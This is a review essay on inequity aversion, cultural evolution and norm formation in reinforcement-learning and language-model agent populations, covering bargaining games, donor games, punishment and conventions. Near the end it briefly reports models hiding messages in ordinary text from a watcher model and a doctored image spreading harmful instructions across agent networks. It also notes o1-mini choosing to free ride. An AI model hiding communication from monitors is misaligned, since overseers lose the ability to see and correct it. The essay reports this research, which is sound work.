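In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang and colleagues trained agents on a reward that includes a social term and let selection in a population change the weight of that term. They note that evolutionary theory predicts such weights will not evolve towards altruism if agents meet at random, because random meetings leave no lasting differences between groups.

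One solution is for cooperators to seek each other out, but they need a reliable sign of who cooperates, which games of this kind normally do not provide. Ahmed and Karlapalem's simulated agents did not have this problem because they could see everyone's total payoff. Hughes and colleagues also let their agents see one another's rewards, so a dislike of inequity might help such agents choose partners. However, the agents in Cleanup and Harvest cannot leave their group.

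A simpler way to give an agent a social motive is to reward it partly for its own earnings and partly for the group's average, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes as a common form of altruism. In the four-player public goods game, an agent that gives a token loses a net 0.6 tokens and raises the average by 0.15. It therefore gives if the average makes up more than 80 per cent of its reward, whatever the others do. An inequity-averse agent is more cautious and does not give when others free ride.

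Rewarding agents only for the group's total has another problem, which Hughes and colleagues mention as a reason for their approach. Each agent receives the same reward no matter who does the work, so some agents learn to do little. The problem gets worse as the group grows.

Hughes and colleagues found that the right mix of agents differed between their two games. McKee, Gemp and colleagues studied the effect of mixing more systematically in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used Social Value Orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. For a learning agent, this orientation is a target balance between the agent's own reward and other agents' rewards. The agent receives more reward when the actual balance is close to the target.

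Agents trained in mixed populations behaved more flexibly and performed better than agents from populations where everyone had the same target. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), populations of uniformly altruistic agents also earned relatively high rewards, but some agents seemed to become lazy and others highly specialised. Specialists may do well only with the partners they trained with. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the effect of mixed preferences on cooperation with unfamiliar partners as under-explored.

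McKee and colleagues' result supports training agents with different preferences, but it doesn't explain where those preferences come from, because the researchers again set them.

### Offers and refusals by language models

Developers train language models to continue text, using enormous amounts of human writing, and then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Developers don't set an α or a β for these models, so researchers have to infer any dislike of inequity from the models' choices, as they do with people.

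Early studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists one from 2024 in which GPT-3.5 bargained much like people and GPT-4 was closer to pure self-interest. The paper summarizes the wider literature as finding that models are fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to what game theory predicts for selfish players. These differences are nearly opposite, so the summary is of little use for predicting what any given model will do.

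Newer models vary just as widely. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game on six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The last column of the table gives the α that would produce each model's average minimum acceptable offer under Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
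| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average. Four of the six models have a lower α than the pooled human average, and GPT-5 mini plays almost exactly like a selfish player.

Inequity aversion cannot explain the average offers above half. Such an offer leaves the proposer with less than an equal split would, and with less than the responder gets. A responder who would accept it should also accept an equal split. The models' explanations often described refusal as the main risk. In one case, Mistral recommended giving away $9 of $10 to avoid ending up with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite encourages this generosity.

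The averages also hide how much a single model's offers can depend on its role and on who the responder is. With $10 at stake, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 would give another AI about 92 per cent when playing for itself, but only about 20 per cent when advising a person. DeepSeek's offers were 27 percentage points higher when the responder was a person, while Gemma's were 24 points lower.

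### Estimates of the two dislikes

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated both of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller Google model. The estimates were 0.454 for α, which measures aversion to getting less than a partner, and 0.542 for β, which measures aversion to getting more. This suggests that the model is slightly more averse to getting more than to getting less, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed the reverse for people.

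The estimate of α does not fit Gemma's behaviour, however. A responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse an offer of 1 or 2 units out of 10, yet Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. To accept 1 out of 10, it would need an α of 0.125 or less. An α that low makes the gap between the two dislikes larger. But Gemma's offers are weak evidence of a high β, because a proposer may offer nearly half simply to avoid a refusal.

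In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models in a dictator game, where the proposer loses nothing if the offer is refused and so has no need to offer more to avoid a refusal. Most of the models still offered close to half. The main exceptions were Gemma 3, which offered nothing or almost nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick.

Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequity more than people do. This is only partly justified, because they estimate three quantities from each model's offers: its dislike of getting less than the other player (α), its dislike of getting more (β), and the amount of randomness in its choices. The offers provide only two measurements, how quickly choices become rarer below an equal split and how quickly they become rarer above it, so several combinations of the three quantities fit equally well. For Microsoft's Phi 4,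 their estimates work out to an α of 1.82 and a β of 1.48, but an α of 0.24 and a β of 0.81 would predict the same offers with about a third as much randomness.

The finding about β is more reliable than the exact figures, because a dictator that prefers an equal split must have a β above 0.5, however random its choices are. That is well above the human average of 0.331. The game provides much less information about α, because a dictator never has to accept less than its partner.

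### How stable the preferences are

Some of these preferences changed with the wording of the task, though a preference should not depend on wording. Cook and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent when it advised the dictator and about 44 per cent when it played the dictator itself. Models also became more selfish when the researchers presented the same choice as a currency exchange instead of a division of money.

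In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether language models' preferences carry over from simple choices to social dilemmas. They gave three newer models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) ten established tests of preferences and five of their own. They also had the models play a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about managing a shared resource. They told the models what rule their partner would follow.

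All three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own in the tests, but gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas. The gap between the two players hardly mattered in either setting. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the tests imply a β of about 0.5 and an α of about −0.5, since a model that values both players' money equally has no aversion to being behind. The dilemmas imply that both are close to 0.

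Abels and colleagues' estimates from one dilemma helped to predict the models' choices in the others, so the models were not simply inconsistent. But the consistency was mainly in their concern for their own payoff. A developer who relied on the tests would expect these models to be much more generous in a dilemma than they are.

### Preference or imitation

Language models are trained on text about the same experiments that researchers use to test them, so a fair offer may simply reproduce a published result. Phi 4's explanation for an offer of 40 per cent in the dictator game was partly that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That finding comes from the ultimatum game and is irrelevant to the dictator game, where a refusal takes nothing from the proposer.

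Araujo and Uhlig considered whether their models were copying published results and found little sign of it in the models' explanations. But they warned that an explanation does not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Some explanations recommended tit-for-tat, although the game had only one round.

Imitation can also reproduce finer details of human behaviour. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused unfair offers more often after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do in some experiments. The paper suggests this may be because the models' training text describes these effects so often.

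Other behaviour is harder to trace to a published result. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents acted erratically when they knew only the total of everyone's actions, although the total was enough to calculate their own payoffs. The paper interprets this as a sign of built-in fairness, which is plausible because an agent that compares itself with others would need to know what each of them did. But the agents may also have struggled to calculate their payoffs from the total.

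An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) does this for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It gave models a description of an experiment that pointed either to loss aversion or to the opposite, then had them choose which bets to accept. Researchers could tell a model about an invented society where people happily accept a tenth of the money. If the model then stopped refusing such offers, it was probably imitating whatever it took to be normal. If it had a stable dislike of getting less, it would keep refusing.

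The present evidence favours the view that language models imitate human fairness, or at least that they have a collection of habits learned from text and later training, and that which habit appears depends on the wording of the task. People also learn some of their fairness from others, so a model's fairness would not be less real just because it was learned. But language models cannot show how inequity aversion first evolved, because they learned from people who already had it.

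Explicit instructions had a much stronger effect than the models' own tendencies. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about equality, the estimated weight on equality in the dilemmas rose from near 0 to 0.98 out of a possible 1. The effects of other instructions varied more between games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 when they managed a shared resource.

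## Populations of AI agents that learn from one another

Abels and colleagues changed how language models behaved by telling them what to care about. Agents' behavior can also change without such instructions, for example if users copy the settings of agents that do well, or if new agents read what successful ones have written. Boyd and Richerson's account depends on this kind of social learning, so researchers can test parts of it on populations of agents.

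### Gifts between strangers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early and direct test. Twelve agents, all copies of one language model, start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides what share of its units to give the other, who receives double that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain from giving only through indirect reciprocity.

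The gains from giving compound because agents can pass on what they have received. If all twelve agents keep everything, each ends with 10 units. If they always give a tenth of what they have, they end with an average of about 19 units, compared with about 394 if they always give half and 30,720 if they always give everything.

A donor sees what share the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. If a donor knows only that A gave nothing to B, A looks like a free rider. But if B had just given nothing to C, A may have been refusing to help a free rider. If donors cannot tell these cases apart, an agent that refuses free riders damages its own reputation. Agents that give to everybody avoid this, and once they are common, free riders can return.

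The agents also learn from one another. Before playing, each writes down a strategy in a sentence. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes a modified strategy for itself. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Cooperation rose on average among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The agents' final wealth declined over the generations in all five GPT-4o runs. Some Gemini runs improved for a while and then declined sharply. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20 per cent, while one in the tenth generation planned to open with 6 per cent. The corresponding figures for Claude were 40 and 62 per cent.

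Two of the five Claude runs failed to produce cooperation. Their average gifts in the first generation were 44 and 47 per cent, while the three successful runs began at 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold to cooperate. This would make sense, since generosity brings little benefit when few others are generous. But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if the opening gifts made no difference, the two failed runs would have the lowest opening gifts one time in ten.

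The longer record of past gifts seems to have helped. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. Later models may also be better at distinguishing a justified refusal from a selfish one. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge donors in similar games and found that most model families were moving away from judging the gift alone, towards a norm that supports more cooperation. However, the donor's gender and apparent cultural background, inferred from names, also affected the judgements of nearly all the models.

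### Punishment in the donor game

In another version, a donor could punish the recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, the Claude agents ended up richer on average, and more of their runs succeeded. The Gemini agents ended up much poorer because they punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters. The GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65 per cent, and their results hardly changed.

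Claude agents punished others in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, too few for the punishments themselves to have had much effect. The threat of punishment may be enough to explain the improvement, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them. Models of human punishment also predict that effective threats are rarely carried out. But success varied so much between Claude runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

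All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The results show that populations of different models can develop in different directions under the same rules, but not which current models would cooperate.

### Generosity without selection

The main doubt about the Claude result is that Claude may tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one. Vallinder and Hughes asked newcomers to modify the survivors' advice, so this tendency would make gifts rise over ten generations even if generous agents were no more likely to survive than stingy ones.

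Suppose twelve agents give 50 per cent on average. The six survivors give an average of 51 per cent, and the six newcomers who read the survivors' strategies give 55 per cent, so the next generation averages 53 per cent. Selection accounts for one percentage point of the increase and rewriting for the other two.

Vallinder and Hughes raise the possibility that rewriting itself makes strategies more generous. In the most successful Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. There are also signs of selection. Survivors were increasingly generous relative to the agents that dropped out in six generations of the Claude run, but in only two of the GPT-4o run. And if rewriting always made strategies more generous, gifts should have risen in all five Claude runs, but in two they did not. Rewriting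 could still explain those two runs if it makes strategies more or less generous depending on which ones newcomers read.

If Claude agents become more generous, it matters whether selection or rewriting was responsible, though their users may not care. The cause matters for the comparison with people because Boyd and Richerson say that norms spread when those who hold them succeed. It also matters for predicting what happens next, because drift caused by rewriting depends on how a particular model rewrites text and could reverse when a developer releases a new version.

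### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate selection from drift. Its twenty agents solve arithmetic problems instead of exchanging gifts. They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they try to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers, and they earn 100 units of currency for any answer.

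In one market, a wrong answer costs an agent 500 units, so it needs to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to profit. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every word or part of a word it writes. An agent starts with 1,000 units and leaves the market when its balance falls below zero. The model then creates a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody tells the agents about the payments or the danger of bankruptcy, so they cannot plan for either.

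The neutral condition has no payments. In each round, the experimenters remove two agents at random, and the model creates their replacements by rewriting the instructions of other randomly chosen agents. Any consistent change in this condition must come from the rewriting. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Text per answer, first to last round |
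|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 units |
| Writing costs money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 units |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 units |

Selection may not explain all of the gain in accuracy in the first market. Accuracy rose there by 57 percentage points, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out drift. If the neutral rise was not due to chance, rewriting could account for about half the gain in the first market.

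Selection still had its own effect. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was significantly higher when mistakes cost money and significantly lower when writing cost money. Agents that paid for their text also wrote significantly less. Drift alone could explain only the rise in the amount of text in the first market.

Accuracy fell to 10 per cent even though neither market rewarded wrong answers. Selection for short answers removed the written working that helps the model do arithmetic correctly. By the end, one agent's instructions began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs in this market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

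These agents never had to cooperate, so the experiment does not show whether selection or drift made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more generous. The same control could test this in the donor game. Researchers could choose the six survivors at random and still tell newcomers that the advice came from the best performers, because that description may affect what newcomers write. If gifts rose just as much, selection would not be needed to explain the increase.

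### Mixed models and larger groups

Vallinder and Hughes used copies of one model in each run, but in practice agents from different developers are likely to meet. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, combined strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies that were either "Collective", putting the group first, or "Selfish", and had the model turn each strategy into a short computer program. The programs then played in place of the models, which made it practical to study hundreds of agents.

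Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chooses a model and one of the two attitudes. After several games, each user looks at another user picked at random and is more likely to copy that user's choices if that user earned more. This is payoff-biased imitation, with occasional random changes. They ran the simulation for 2,000 generations with groups of either four or 64, and repeated it 100 times for each of three games.

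In the public goods game, each unit a player contributes produces 2 for the group. In the collective risk game, the group receives a benefit only if at least half its members contribute. In the shared resource game, players who take too much leave less to grow back. The table shows the final share of users with Collective strategies and the group's total earnings, where 0 per cent is the worst possible total and 100 per cent is the best.

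| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, imitation led to poor results in every game. GPT's Selfish strategies were the most common in the public goods game, where 65 per cent of users had them. When Willis and colleagues had GPT's strategies play only each other, groups with a Selfish majority came close to the worst possible result. Users therefore copied a strategy that earned more than its rivals in mixed groups but very little once most users had it.

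Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains why cooperation survived better in groups of four. Small groups drawn at random sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents, and if these groups earn much more than others, users will copy their members. But this effect is not enough to favour agents that always contribute to the public good. In random groups of four, the between-group share of variation, *F*, is about 0.25, so the gain between groups would have to be three times the loss within them, whereas in this game the two are equal.

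A more likely explanation is how the strategies respond to other players. Many Collective strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's strategies typically required one other contributor in a group of four, while Gemini's were closer to requiring all three. This is a form of reciprocity, which Boyd and colleagues found much harder to sustain as groups grow.

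If payoffs had no effect on imitation, chance and random changes would leave about half the users with each attitude. The 40 per cent share of Collective users in the public goods game so suggests that selection worked against Collective strategies even in groups of four, though less strongly than in groups of 64. In the shared resource game, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, divided almost equally between the two attitudes. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever their attitude, so the good result in that game came more from the choice of model than from users becoming less selfish.

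The groups re-form at random, so unlike the groups in Boyd and Richerson's theory, they cannot keep their own norms or replace one another. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has a design closer to the theory. It tests language models in Efferson and colleagues' three scenarios of repeated meetings, group competition, and both together. Even this design could show that competition spreads norms only if the groups passed their norms on.

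### Which models pay to punish

Willis and colleagues' agents could respond to a free rider only by withholding their own contributions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models punish and reward one another in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Agents in the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

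If all seven players choose the group with sanctions and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping his 20. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which costs him 18. Rewards could also cancel it, but the others would have to give each contributor about 16 tokens more than they gave a free rider. Those tokens would stay within the group, however.

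The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers' data on humans came from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to none by the end | 1.66 |
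| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini, reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview, reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less. The explanations from o1-mini support this, since many of them gave free riding as the way to maximise its own payoff. The calculation is correct, but the instructions set neither the models' own payoff nor the group's as the goal.

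However, the results do not show that more reasoning makes a model less cooperative. When o3-mini used more reasoning, its average contribution rose, although free riding was also most common at its highest reasoning setting. The ordinary and reasoning models also differ in other parts of their training, and o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini had only one run each. These models are now out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that capable models can free ride than that the most capable ones will.

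The models differed from people more consistently in how they used sanctions. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Llama's agents contributed as much as people and nearly always chose the group with sanctions, but they hardly ever punished. Rarely punishing may work among copies of a model that seldom free rides, but these results don't show whether such agents would punish a free-riding agent from another developer.

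### Learning which acts to punish

The models in these games could draw on what people have written about punishment. Reinforcement-learning agents start without that knowledge and have to learn both how to punish and whom to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put eight of these agents at a time in a simulated world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one kind is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, any berry it eats is worth only 1 point to it.

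Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the damage came too late, as it did in Harvest. The researchers then made the berry taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, who could punish it. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35, but punishing a marked agent also earned the punisher 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents first became better at punishing offenders, and only then learned to avoid the berry.

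In a third condition, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. The agents became better at avoiding the poisonous berry and punished innocent agents less often. The extra rule gave them more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. The group's total earnings were higher only in the middle of training, partly because each justified punishment still reduced the group's total by 20 points. The version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports that the harmless-berry taboo improved overall returns.

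Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can keep a useless rule in place. Köster's experiment suggests that a useless rule can also help to keep useful ones in place, at least while agents are learning to enforce them. But the experiment leaves out two of the hardest problems in the human theory. The taboos are built into the environment, so the agents never have to develop a norm. Agents also receive a reward for punishing, so none of them gains by leaving punishment to others.

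Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed rule in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents can see every punishment in the population, and each learns from these examples which acts the group disapproves of. Norms emerged in these populations. The researchers gave the agents a motive to punish the acts that the group disapproves of, just as Hughes and colleagues gave theirs inequity aversion. This motive resembles the psychology that Chudek and Henrich think people evolved for recognising and enforcing norms. A tendency to punish whatever others punish could also spread a harmful rule, and Vinitsky and colleagues treat the question of when norms benefit the group as a separate one.

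### Conventions among language models

Language models can settle on a shared convention without punishment, when every agent gains from doing what the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each member of a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

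With each of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, all the agents eventually picked the same letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also converged. No agent can gain here by exploiting another, so the experiment shows how a population coordinates but gives little evidence about whether its members would give something up to cooperate.

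Language models' training data may also include descriptions of this kind of experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results would look the same if the models were drawing on their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that agents have to adapt to conventions that change during the experiment. A model that recognised the game could infer that the aim is to agree, but not which letter the others would pick. The objection is stronger against the claim that models invented the idea of a convention than against the finding that their interactions determined which convention they adopted.

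Those interactions also favoured some letters over others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, individual agents picked each about equally often at first, yet populations agreed on M more often than on Q. Testing single agents at the start would therefore not have revealed this bias. Ashery and colleagues traced it to how agents reacted to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, a Llama 3.1 agent returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

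The bias matters for Boyd and Richerson's theory, which depends on groups having different norms. Separate populations of the same model may tend towards the same convention, which would leave few differences for competition between groups to act on. Populations of different models might differ more, since the favoured letters varied between models.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many dissenting agents, always using the alternative, it took to overturn an established convention. The number depended on the model and on the convention. In one case, a single agent in a population of 48 was enough, while in another the dissenters had to make up 67 per cent of the population. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on Q switched to M without any dissenters.

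## What the human accounts imply for norms among AI systems

In these experiments, researchers decided which agents met, what they earned and whose strategies newcomers read. Outside the laboratory, people and firms decide these things and use agents for their own purposes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when many such agents interact. It touches on most of the conditions that matter in the human accounts, but there is little direct evidence on agents in everyday use, so much of the comparison has to be inferred.

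| What the human accounts need | Whether AI agents have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settle on different norms | Yes, even on one base model | Experiments |
| Differences that last | Perhaps only until the developer replaces the model | Inference |
| Copying of successful or common behaviour | Yes, through prompts and memory, and probably training data | Experiments; inference for training data |
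| Competition between groups | Plausible between firms' agents, mainly for customers | Inference |
| Cheap detection of free riders | Recording is cheap, but agents can hide messages | Experiments with older models |
| A payoff of one's own to compare | Unclear when an agent acts for somebody else | Inference |
| Freedom to leave a bad partner | Often the user has it and the agent does not | Inference |

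### Groups that share a model

Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar base models to power many agents, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Groups of agents can still have different norms if the same model behaves differently in different groups. Vallinder and Hughes studied five populations of Claude agents that began with identical instructions, and three became generous while two did not. Pilgrim and colleagues found an even cleaner split between two arithmetic markets, where every population charged for its text ended up less accurate than every population charged for its mistakes. The Claude result is closer to Boyd and Richerson's theory, because the theory requires groups to differ under the same conditions, and the two markets had different rules.

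It is less certain how long such differences would last. Migrants enter a human group a few at a time and can learn its customs. A developer that replaces a base model changes every group running on it at once, and instructions that made the old model generous may not work on the new one. Competition between groups of agents would have to take effect before the model is replaced, which may be only a few months. Agents can go through a great many generations in that time. Vallinder and Hughes paid about $10 for each run of ten Claude generations.

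AI systems that share a model might also cooperate without any norm. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. If four copies reason this way in the public goods game, each expects 32 tokens if it gives and 20 if it keeps, so they all give. The human accounts have no equivalent, since people are never that alike. The argument fails if one of the four has different instructions, because that agent can then keep its tokens and still benefit from what the other three give.

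### How norms would pass between agents

Users can copy a successful agent's instructions word for word, which is more faithful than human imitation, but rewriting them is riskier. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well the model could answer factual questions about the articles. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A norm with several conditions, such as one about when it is fair to refuse help, could lose some of those conditions in the same way.

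Agents can also influence one another directly, through messages and shared memory. In one study that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, about a million would be affected after 20 steps. If norms spread this quickly, groups would have little time to settle on different ones.

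Training a new model on text written by agents from every group could mix the groups most thoroughly. It could also produce conformist transmission automatically. A language model chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely word. Suppose a model has learned that three-quarters of agents contribute. At a temperature of 1, it would write "contribute" three-quarters of the time. At 0.8, which Vallinder and Hughes used, it would do so 80 per cent of the time. If each new model learned only from the previous model's text at that setting, the figure would reach 97 per cent after five rounds.

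This arithmetic covers only a single choice between two words, and real developers select and edit their training text. But it suggests that conformity would affect norms differently in AI systems than in people. Human groups stay different because each person copies the majority around her. A model that learned from everybody's text would copy the majority of the whole population, and local norms would disappear.

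### What competition between groups would be

The most obvious competing groups are the fleets of agents that different firms run. One fleet could replace another when its owner wins customers, or a firm could copy its rival's instructions, though this is difficult if the rival keeps them secret. Waring and Acheson point out that a trait outsiders cannot see, such as good bookkeeping, may still spread if groups without it fail.

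A firm also controls how much its own agents differ. If each firm gives all its agents the same instructions, but instructions differ between firms, all the variation lies between fleets and *F*, the between-group share of variation, is 1. Free riders then cannot multiply inside a fleet, so any norm that helps the fleet can spread. If 50 agents from different owners instead meet at random in a market, *F* is about 0.02, and a norm that disadvantages its followers can spread only if its gain between groups is more than 49 times its loss within them. In *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary note that several major transitions in evolution depended on suppressing conflict among the members of a group, which a firm can do in its own fleet by editing the agents' instructions.

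The cultural account therefore gives much more reason to expect cooperation within a firm's fleet than between fleets. It also implies that the norms that spread will be those that help the owner. Vallinder and Hughes interpret the generations in their study in two ways. Users may abandon agents that do worse than their peers', or providers may change the instructions or models of agents that underperform. In both cases, people select for results they can see, and not directly for how an agent treats a stranger's agent. Fairness towards outsiders could then fade, as accuracy did in Pilgrim's market, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

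Selection could even favour hostility between agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that if people choose agents by how they perform relative to others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain. An agent could then overtake a close rival by giving up 1 unit of its own resources to destroy 2 of the rival's.

### Whether cheap logs solve the monitoring problem

In the 2003 model by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, altruistic punishment failed when punishers lost a fixed amount of payoff by monitoring others. Software can record every message and payment automatically, but someone still has to read the records. Suppose that reading one agent's log lowers the reader's payoff by 0.002 on that model's scale. In a group of 50, an agent that reads everybody's log loses about 0.1 per round, so punishers again face a steady loss. If each agent instead reads two logs at random and reports free riders to the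 group, it loses only 0.004, and a free rider escapes notice in about 13 per cent of rounds. The chance of escape is almost the same in a group of 1,000. Logs that take little effort to read could therefore largely remove this obstacle, provided that agents report honestly.

Norms help less if agents can hide what they are doing. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in ordinary text for another to find, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do so. The models succeeded more often when the sender and recipient shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. These models are old, and later ones may be better at both hiding messages and finding them.

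The model's other conditions still apply. An agent has no use for money, so a fine changes behaviour only if earnings affect which agents' instructions people copy, or if the agent learns from the loss.

Logs that are easy to keep and search could also make useless or harmful norms harder to remove among AI agents than among humans. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise any rule, but their result requires people to punish those who fail to punish. Krasnow and colleagues call this a questionable assumption about real humans. It is less questionable for software, which could search a log for every case where an agent failed to fine a rule-breaker, and then fine that agent.

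### Whose payoff an agent compares

The agents in Harvest ate their own apples, but an agent that sells a bicycle for someone keeps none of the money. Suppose the seller would accept 80 and the buyer would pay up to 100, so the sale creates a gain of 20. If the seller's agent treats the seller's gain as its own, and its dislike of getting more than the other side (β) is above 0.5, it will ask for 90 even if it could get 100, and the seller will lose the other 10. A buyer's agent with the average human dislike of getting less (α = 0.467) would refuse a price of 96, and its user would lose a gain of 4 that she might have wanted.

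The agent also has to know what the other side gains. Hammond and colleagues note that bargainers often do not know how much the other side values a deal, and have reasons to conceal how much they value it themselves. The agent could also compare the parties' wealth, as well as their gains from the deal. A price of 90 divides the gain equally even if the seller is a pensioner and the buyer is a large company. Human experiments cannot settle which comparison an agent should make, because the players in them act for themselves.

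Hammond and colleagues list inequity aversion among the motives that have improved cooperation between learning agents. But they doubt that anyone can always adjust agents' goals, and they think it may be more feasible to reduce traits such as vengefulness through training. The two aims could conflict, because agents trained not to retaliate might also stop imposing the fines that protected the apples in Harvest.

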